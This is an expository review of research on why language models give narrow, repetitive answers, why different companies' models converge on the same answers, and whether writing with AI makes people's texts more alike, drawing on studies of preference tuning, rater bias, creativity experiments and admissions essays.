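Suppose a model produces the metaphor "river" with probability 0.5, the metaphor "thief" with 0.3 and nonsense with 0.2. Each metaphor earns a reward of 1 and nonsense earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each metaphor has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying that advantage by each metaphor's probability gives an update of 0.10 for "river" and 0.06 for "thief". "River" gains more although the two are equally good, and its larger share then gives it a still larger update.

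Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The program found both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time. In language, a stock idea that can be worded in many ways might have a similar advantage.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly concludes that training is more likely to reinforce correct answers that were already likely under the base model, and that it raises their probability more when it does. Among wrong answers, it suppresses the most common ones most strongly.

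Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable, because their proof covers only training on reward alone. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and the optimum of the combined objective keeps equally good answers in the ratio they had in the reference model. The feedback loop also requires some answers to be worse than others. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model does not change.

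Still, a penalty does not guarantee variety. Sinha and colleagues trained a small Google model, with a KL penalty, on puzzles that have a known set of valid solutions. After standard training, its samples covered only 16% of the valid solutions to one kind of puzzle, compared with 44% when they altered the reward to cancel the advantage of popular answers. The gap suggests that much of the narrowness was avoidable. They did not report the model's coverage before this training alongside these figures, so we can't tell from them how much variety standard training removed.

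Olmo 3 provides a test outside the laboratory, because its final reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty. Average diversity changed little at that stage, but Karouzos and colleagues found that on one set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's. Training can therefore severely narrow a model's answers on a task it rewards directly without narrowing everything the model writes.

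### Raters who prefer the familiar

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters are biased even between equally good answers, a possibility this section has so far left out. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If raters bring this tendency, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, to their work, they will favour conventional answers even when a less familiar one is just as good.

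A base model's probability for a text is a rough measure of how conventional it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Among answers of equal merit, the bias raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.05, the power is 4. Two equally good answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then get weights of 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.130 and 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16. Without the bias, the probabilities would stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

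To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

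When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. This is a modest effect on a single judgement, but a ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. At the optimum with a β of 0.05, that gap would multiply the more typical answer's probability relative to the other's by about 1,100. The usual effect could be far smaller, because two answers from one model to the same prompt may differ in typicality by much less than a standard deviation of these pairs.

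The estimates of α should not go straight into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Inserting 0.57 directly, with β at 0.05, gives a power of about 12. For answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent coefficient on the total is 200 times smaller, which gives a power of about 1.06. This much smaller power can still matter, because the probabilities of whole texts differ by enormous factors.

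This preference may not all be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or detail, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. Raters who chose it would be rewarding quality. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets, and the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They did not match those answers on correctness, so quality could explain more of that result. There is good evidence that raters' choices favour typical text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason.

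### What explains the narrowing before preference tuning?

Most of Olmo 3's loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before training used any comparisons between answers, so raters' preference for familiar answers cannot have directly caused that loss. Neither can the KL-regularized objective, which SFT does not use. Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop does not apply either, because it requires a model to train on its own answers, and SFT uses fixed examples.

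A simpler explanation fits better, which is that SFT trains a model to copy its examples, including their lack of variety. SFT raises the probability of each example answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if every prompt comes with one target answer, the optimal model gives that answer a probability of 1.

The outcome is different when the examples are varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small assistant models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, in three of the four models. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with too much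 variety and others with too little, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's outputs, but a model trained on narrow examples will reproduce their narrowness. This fits the large early loss of diversity in the Olmo 3 Think line, whose examples came from two teacher models. The survey answers were much shorter and simpler than essays, so recovering the source's variety might take far more data for open-ended writing.

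Dierking and colleagues show that one-sided data can narrow a model whether it is trained with SFT, DPO or RLHF. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. All three methods made the chosen side dominate, including on topics absent from training. With SFT, this took only a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The experiment was deliberately extreme, and ordinary training data mix many aims, but the SFT result shows that a model can become one-sided without preference tuning.

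The preference theories help explain why later training fails to restore what SFT removed. The SFT model is the reference model in the formula, so if SFT left the thief metaphor at 2%, equal rewards will keep it there.

These theories fit the Instruct line best, since its DPO stage removed much of the variety that SFT had left. Even there, the psychology of human raters can't be the full explanation, because GPT models judged some of the pairs. In one of the four extra datasets that Zhang and colleagues checked, GPT-4 replaced the human raters, and its choices also favoured text to which base models assign high probability. A judging model may have learned this preference from people, or it may favour text that resembles its own.

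## Do different companies' models give the same answers?

One student may write an essay with ChatGPT and another with Claude. If the two models favour different answers, the essays may have little in common, however repetitive each model is. In *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best-paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that different companies' models give similar answers. Later studies have corrected parts of their argument, but comparisons with people support its main claim.

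### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues took real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out 26,070 that had more than one good answer. They include "Write a May the 4th joke" and "Name one meaning of life." Three people rated each of 100 requests, and in 89 cases a majority judged the request open-ended. However, about 19% of the ratings allowed for fewer than three reasonable answers, and some agreement between models is unavoidable on such requests.

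In the main experiment, more than 70 models each answered 100 requests 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. For the 25 models the paper covers in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82.

Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models produced the same nine-word motto, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the match is weak evidence of agreement between different companies' models.

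For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers given by 25 models. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model, so the team took eight as a sign of strong convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated what would happen if the models were instead interchangeable. A random draw of 50 answers would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, so it would include about 22 of the 25 models on average (25 × 0.875). Eight is well below 22, and neither team knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

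### One favourite metaphor

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed just two clusters, a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues made almost the same request to 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each. They also reanalysed 2,150 answers from 43 models, shared by the original team. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, then listed what each answer compared time to.

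| Time compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because some answers gave several metaphors and the table omits many rarer ones. The new answers contained 37 different metaphors, and the original answers contained 144. Neither set had a second large group. The 43 models are not the same selection as the 25 in the original figure, but a weaver cluster of any size should have appeared among them too.

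The two clusters probably came from the way the original team plotted the answers. They reduced each answer's embedding to two numbers, which Schaeffer and colleagues found kept only 18% to 19% of the variation in the 2,150 answers. Clustering methods applied to fuller embeddings produced between 4 and 44 groups, though some coarse settings gave two. Because the number of clusters depends so much on the method, the count of metaphors is better evidence.

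This correction does not weaken the case that different companies' models agree, because answers dominated by one metaphor agree more than answers split between two. Of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river. The models differed more in how they presented their answers. Three of Google's models offered several metaphors to choose from more than 80% of the time, while OpenAI's never did.

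Answers about time are unusually similar, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics and had Claude Fable 5 sort a sample of the answers by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time, but only 24% of those about hope and 23% about nature.

### How much similarity comes from the shared prompt?

Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of answers to the same prompt pass the 0.8 threshold even though they express different ideas. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% pass when a language model sorts the answers by idea, and 32% pass when a clustering method does. A pair above the threshold can therefore include one answer about a river and another about a thief.

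Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 in one of their tests, which is two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real, despite their criticism. But the 61% refers to answers from the same model, so the difference is not evidence that different companies' models agree. Jiang and colleagues may also have counted sets of answers by their average similarity instead of counting individual pairs, which would make the ratio unreliable.

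The similarity between different models, 0.71 to 0.82, is more relevant. Some pairs of models barely exceed the median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas, and the closest pairs exceed it by about 0.1. This is a rough comparison because it compares averages with medians, and the two studies used different sets of models and requests. It suggests that different companies' models do agree, but much less than a reader might assume from a score of 0.8.

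### Are people's answers more varied?

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide the human baseline that both earlier studies lacked. They selected 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had at least three human answers. The researchers then had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times.

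Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657 when they came from two people, 0.750 when they came from two different models, and 0.857 when they came from the same model. Most of the similarity between different models is therefore also present between people who answer the same prompt. But different models' answers were still 0.093 more similar than people's, a little under half the 0.200 difference between a single model's answers and people's.

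The models came from five families, each from a different developer. Every pair of families scored at least 0.717, so the excess does not depend on comparing large and small versions of the same model. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text outside English, which made their answers look varied.

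The main weakness is that the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and long answers may resemble each other because they cover the same standard points. To test for this, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, and the gap between people and a single model barely changed. They did not report the same test for answers from different models, so length could still explain some of the 0.093.

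### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the problems of length and embeddings by asking for single words. The study covered 105 models from more than twenty developers and 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", with eight tries for most models. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. The top answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 categories and 58% in the median category. Asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

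Even models that did not give the most common answer often gave the same alternative. When asked for an inventor, those that did not name Edison named Tesla 95% of the time.

To compare the models with people, Parikh used older surveys in which American undergraduates listed members of a category, and counted only each student's first answer. Twenty categories appeared in both the surveys and the census.

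| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the top answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Trees: oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruits: orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Countries: United States | 0.2% | 66% |
| Effective number of answers, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The last row uses only each model's most frequent answer, so repetition within a model does not count as agreement between models. The gap is still large.

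The experiment was not matched, because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models had to choose one, and the surveys date from around 2004. The students were also a narrow group, which may explain why so many named their own country. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers and widened the gap.

The wording of the request also matters a great deal. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", diamond made up 30% of the answers, but a smaller set of models answered diamond 88% of the time when the request was for "a precious stone". The census measures agreement between models given identical requests, and people rarely word theirs identically.

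### Creativity tests and stories

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and 22 models the same creativity tests: suggesting unusual uses for objects such as a fork, writing chains of associated words, and listing ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. For the statistical tests, Wenger and Kenett kept only seven models, each from a different developer, so that similarity between versions of one model could not produce the result.

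Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as people's, but different models' answers were much more alike than different people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how people and models format their answers. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's. The participants worked online, and some may have used chatbots despite the checks, which would have made the human answers more alike and led the study to underestimate the gap.

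Seven models are a small sample, and results from word lists may not apply to essays. *Echoes in AI* (2025) finds that, in longer texts, plot details recur as well as words. In one set of 100 generated texts, 16 used a bakery as a landmark. That count alone does not show how often human writers would choose a bakery, or whether other companies' models would.

### Why would competitors' models agree?

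Training that makes each model repetitive does not by itself make different models agree. If two models give answer i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the chance that their answers match is

P(match) = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Suppose two companies' base models, when asked to name a tree, each answer oak 40% of the time and pine and maple 30% each. Their answers match with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. If both companies' training raises oak to 95% and leaves 2.5% for each of the other trees, the answers match about 90% of the time. If one company's training raises oak to 95% and the other's raises pine to 95%, the answers match only about 5% of the time, although the models have become equally repetitive.

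A model can repeat itself without agreeing with other models. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight tries, while most models answered cheddar and apple. An explanation of agreement must therefore account for why different companies' models have the same favourites, as well as why each model repeats its own.

Companies train their base models on much of the same public text, which could give the models the same favourite answers from the start. Parikh tested this by having base models rank the most popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the 105 models' overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This fits the evidence that convergence is already latent in base models.

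Word frequency alone does not explain the favourites. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", yet models gave it in only 4 of 828 answers when asked for a vegetable. If models chose words in proportion to their frequency, the top answer would make up about 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%. The favourites may depend on how often a word appears as an example of its category, which Parikh did not measure.

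*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgements, suggests that similar model designs, a common pretraining objective and overlapping fine-tuning methods may all contribute to similar answers across companies. Parikh's results show how fine-tuning could do so. In the largest Olmo model tested, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers matching the overall favourite from 23% to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer the question at all. Later stages added only a few points.

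Methods can also reduce agreement. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 models descend from the same base model, but their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. The newer model gave the same answer eight times in a row in only 7 categories, compared with 35 for the older one. By contrast, written-out reasoning made answers more conventional in 22 of 25 models that let users turn it off.

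**Training on other models' outputs.** A model trained on text from another company's model can pick up the answers that model gives most often. The similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3's answers had a similarity of 0.81 with those of a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, compared with 0.79 for OpenAI's own GPT-4 Turbo and 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by AI-written text as possible causes, but tested neither. Similar length and formatting could also raise the scores.

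The base version of the largest Olmo model never gave the word "serendipity" in 199 tries, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, an artificial tool for generating random words returned it more often than any other word. This suggests how a common answer could spread through synthetic data, though a correlation in one model cannot show that those examples caused the change.

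Models might agree because they have learned what people usually say. In the 14 categories with full human data, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given. But the models and the students had the same top answer in only 5 of those categories. Human preferences may therefore explain the range of answers models are likely to give, but not which answer they give most often or why they give it so often.

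Shared data and similar training together fit these results best. Training on much of the same text leads base models to give many of the same answers high probability, and each company's fine-tuning makes those answers even more likely. Training on other companies' outputs probably adds to the agreement, but measuring how much would require training records that the largest companies do not publish.

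## Do people who write with the same AI produce similar texts?

In controlled experiments, people who write with the same AI produce more similar texts than people who write without AI, though the effect is usually small. These experiments therefore measure how much of the similarity among a model's outputs remains after users make their own choices and edits.

### The first experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten questions, such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session a writer produced three essays: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT (text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF). With either model, the writer could press Tab to see five continuations, then accept,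 edit or reject them. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten per question in each condition.

Another model then reduced each essay to a list of key points, and the researchers measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Essays on the same question scored 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the solo ones, by about 8%.

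Writers used the two models in much the same way, accepting about 70% of the suggestions from each, and the models wrote about a third of the characters. But InstructGPT's five suggestions overlapped with each other almost twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). The software logged every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' own words from the model's. In their own words, the writers repeated common phrases no more than they did when working alone. The extra repetition came from InstructGPT's text.

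This is the most direct evidence linking a model's training to the similarity of its users' writing. However, it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the experiment didn't include a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning.

The small effect makes sense given how much the writers did themselves. The model supplied about 40% of the key points in a typical essay. If each point in one such essay is paired with each point in another, both points come from the model in only about 16% of pairs (0.4 × 0.4). That share would be 100% if both writers had pasted in essays written entirely by the model.

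In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested the effect of taking ideas, rather than text, from an AI. They asked 293 people online to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. The writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had received help.

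Access to five AI ideas raised stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings, which roughly measured how publishable a story was, by 9.0%. The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's cosine similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 11% and 9% of that span.

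In both experiments the control group had no help, so perhaps any shared aid would have made people's work more alike. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) addressed this by comparing ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with instructions such as "Turn it upside down". The analysis covered 33 people who used both tools for eight minutes per task, on problems such as how to make a stuffed toy more fun or what would happen if gravity became very weak. The researchers asked them for ideas that no one else would think of.

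In this small sample, people had more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and described them in more detail. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, because it gave many of them the same ones. A person who looked only at their own list could not have noticed this.

### How much does each new essay add?

An average similarity score doesn't depend on how many texts a group produces, so it may not show how quickly the group runs out of new ideas. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev measured how many new ideas each additional essay adds to a collection, which they call the diversity growth rate. Across three preregistered studies of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.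 The gap widened as the collection grew, and changing the prompts and model settings did not remove it.

An invented example shows why size matters. Suppose every essay contains five ideas, and that people draw theirs from a stock of 1,000 while a model draws from a stock of 200. With a stock of M ideas, the expected number of different ideas in n essays is

M × (1 − (1 − 5/M)ⁿ)

Ten essays by people contain about 49 different ideas, only slightly more than the 45 in ten essays by the model. In 100 essays, the figures are 394 and 184. An experiment that collects ten essays per question could therefore miss most of the loss of ideas in a large population.

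Moon and colleagues compared human essays with essays that GPT-4 wrote by itself. Their result would apply if applicants submitted unedited AI text, which is closer to a worst case than to ordinary assisted writing.

### The pooled effect

The best overall estimate comes from de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a meta-analysis that combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. To qualify, a study had to compare people working with generative AI and people working without it. Because the studies used different measures, including embedding distances and expert ratings, the analysis puts them on a common scale:

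d = (similarity with AI − similarity without AI) / standard deviation

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of the analysis, reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334, which falls between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). The effect is statistically significant and held up when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied the analysis. They also found that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain it, but tests for publication bias are fairly weak with only 19 studies.

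Suppose we pick one text at random from the AI group and one from the unaided group, and compare how similar each is to the rest of its own group. With an effect of this size, the AI text would be the more similar one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. This assumes that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The shift is real across a population, but we can infer very little from it about any one writer.

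The average also covers quite different tasks. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the analysis, describes four categories: divergent thinking (very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip), idea generation (solving a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport), writing and visual art. The effect was strongest for idea generation, and there was no strong evidence of differences among the other three.

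A defined problem has fewer good answers, so we might expect people's answers to converge with or without AI. The pooled result means that AI adds more convergence beyond this. One plausible reason is that people rely more on a chatbot when they need a workable solution than when any unusual use for a paperclip is acceptable.

The analysis also included a few studies of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These also showed a small but significant fall in diversity, which makes it less likely that the effect is due only to laboratory conditions.

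### Does the effect outlast the tool?

A few experiments suggest that people keep producing similar work after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, a 2024 experiment, people who had used ChatGPT for five days gave more AI-like, less varied responses in later tasks without it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that the kind of help mattered. People who had seen a model's list of strategies for generating ideas later produced more similar ideas in an unaided test.

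Padmakumar and He found no such influence on the words their writers typed themselves, but they studied single sessions, and a habit may take longer to form. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the relevant studies and found signs of a lasting effect, but they call the evidence preliminary because there are so few studies.

### Better texts, narrower collections

AI can improve each person's work and still make the collection worse by making the works more alike. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that on creative tasks, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81). It also reports possible publication bias. This gain can't be weighed against the 0.334 increase in similarity, because the two figures measure different things.

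Individual stories can improve while the collection becomes less varied, because readers judge texts a few at a time. Suppose 100 people write stories from 100 different ideas, and readers give them an average of 4 out of 9. A chatbot then offers each writer one of five ideas that readers rate at 5. If everyone accepts, the average rises by a point and the collection shrinks from 100 ideas to five. A reader who sees two of the new stories will get two different ideas about 80% of the time, and so has little reason to mark either down.

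Doshi and Hauser's raters were in a similar position. Each read only six stories, two per topic, so they could call a story novel compared with everything else they had read, but they couldn't tell that dozens of other participants had written something like it.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because a writer who uses AI gets a better story while everyone shares the loss of variety. People who did badly on a separate creativity test gained most. Their novelty ratings rose by 10.7% when they had access to five AI ideas, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Some of the convergence may therefore come from weaker work catching up.

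Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, show this catching-up in detail. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College, using three different prompts for each essay. One prompt asked it only to improve the essay, another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better logical links, and the last told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. With the originals and a set of essays written entirely by AI, this made 6,875 texts, which GPT-5 scored from 1 to 5 on several structural features.

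The table gives the change in the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, relative to the students' originals.

| Feature | "Improve" | Specific instructions | "Your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

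The essays converged most in cohesion. Under the simplest prompt, the least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The gap between them shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05 because the weaker essays improved more. The change in structural originality was less benign, because the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, although essays picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again.

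Inoshita and colleagues conclude that a specific prompt can turn homogenization into diversification. The figures for depth of argument support only the narrower claim that the scores spread out. Essays can get the same score for cohesion while arguing opposite positions, or different scores for depth while making the same points. The increases in the last two rows also depended on the topic. For the Electoral College essays, the scores for movement between abstract and concrete became less varied.

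The model also rewrote each essay in one step, with no student rejecting sentences or asking for another version. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a chatbot does to an essay, but weaker evidence of what it does to a student's thinking.

### Where the person enters the process

If a person does only part of the work, it matters which part. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* using chains of contributors. One contributor planned a story, another wrote it, and two rounds of review and revision followed. Each contributor saw only the story prompt and the work passed on from earlier steps. The data came from 333 participants and 427 story versions, and GPT-4 Turbo did the AI steps.

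Stories written for the same prompt had a semantic diversity of 0.53 in all-human chains and 0.19 in all-AI chains. Readers still rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories. Two of the AI chains independently produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for a lost daughter.

Li and colleagues then gave people a single role in an otherwise automated chain.

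| The person's role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Reviewing made no significant difference to variety, perhaps because the AI reviser could ignore the comments. Stories that people drafted started out about as varied as stories that people planned, but AI revision then removed more variety from the drafted stories. In the all-AI chains, the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated what was already there, while people in the all-human chains more often cut or transformed parts of the plot. Revision was the last step, so when people did it, no AI could later even out their changes.

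The paper recommends having humans do the planning because this kept creativity near the AI level, while human revision lowered it. The diversity results are strong, but with about 24 chains per arrangement, none of the differences in final creativity among the four roles was statistically significant.

The human baseline also needs a small caution, because Li and colleagues removed 40 of the 467 stories they collected on suspicion of outside help somewhere in the chain. Some were off-topic stories about a dragon and a world without pain, which several participants had submitted in different chains. The researchers were probably right to suspect a common source, but removing human stories partly because they resemble each other makes the remaining ones look more varied.

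### Do shared tasks exaggerate the effect?

Doshi and Hauser's design made convergence especially likely. Whenever a writer requested an idea about the sea, GPT-4 received the same prompt, which asked for a three-sentence summary of a story about an adventure on the open seas. Writers could not add their own characters, moods or memories to it. Real users rarely word their requests identically, and Parikh's gemstone test showed how much the wording can matter.

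But a fixed request cannot be the whole explanation. Anderson and colleagues found convergence among participants who used ChatGPT directly, and Padmakumar and He found it with models that continued whatever the writer had already typed. Everyone in their experiments was working on the same few tasks, though.

The chains with human planners offer a better test, because each planner gave the model different material. Their stories closed roughly half of the diversity gap between all-AI and all-human chains, so much of the sameness in the all-AI stories seems to come from giving the model only a shared prompt. The other half of the gap remained even though each story began with a different person's plan.

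Experiments also compare a group in which everyone has access to AI with one in which nobody does. In a mixed population, the effect on the average is smaller. Let s be the share of writers who use AI and Δ the extra similarity between two AI-assisted texts. If assisted texts are no closer than usual to unassisted ones, average similarity rises by

s² × Δ

because only pairs in which both writers used AI are affected. With 30% of writers using AI, the rise is 9% of what an experiment would find, and with 90% it is 81%. Differences in what people are writing about would dilute it further.

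Other features of the experiments lower the estimate. Most tested a single short session, and small groups can hide the loss of new ideas that Moon and colleagues found in larger collections. Doshi and Hauser also blocked copying, which is the easiest way to use a chatbot.

Laboratory studies that give everyone the same task therefore probably overstate how alike any two texts in the culture as a whole will be. Students in a class, however, do answer the same question, often by giving a chatbot the teacher's exact wording, and they are free to paste in the whole reply.

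## Has public writing become more alike since ChatGPT?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the ideas in college applicants' essays have become more alike, and words that chatbots use unusually often have spread through news articles and scientific papers. But the vocabulary of individual texts has mostly become more varied, and two studies of published writing found little or no homogenization. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

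### Admissions essays

Many US colleges ask applicants for a personal statement, an essay that should set each applicant apart. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared statements that 372,793 applicants to four universities wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. Essays written after the release used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay expressed less varied ideas, and whole essays were more alike. With so many essays, even a tiny change would be statistically significant, so the study is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its importance.

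A comparison over time cannot by itself show that AI was the cause. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the study with over 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. It also notes that the applicants were not allowed to use AI.

The team then ran three controlled experiments. According to an opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to generate new ones. Both uses made the wording more varied and the ideas more alike, but the revised essays stayed more distinct than the generated ones.

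The experiments also suggested why variety in words and variety in ideas moved in opposite directions. When people write unaided, essays with more varied words tend to have more varied ideas too. In AI writing, that link was weaker or reversed.

Readers seem to treat varied wording as a sign of creativity. Raters judged the essays from after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, and Moon and colleagues traced this to their more varied wording. In the ratings, this outweighed the loss of variety in ideas, even when human and AI raters considered many essays together.

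The trends were strongest among applicants from minority groups, possibly because applicants with less access to other help use AI more. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that students with little access to tutors and essay coaches may use AI instead. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) describes a review of tens of thousands of essays at one selective college, where language also became more homogeneous after 2022. However, low-income and minority applicants are only partly the same people.

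### What AI rewriting does to style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined style in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They began with about 778,000 texts from 2018 onwards: stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news articles, and abstracts of computer-science papers. They scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated how widely the scores varied each month.

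The scores became less spread out in all three sources after ChatGPT's release. The spread among the abstracts had already been shrinking, but afterward it shrank nearly three times as fast.

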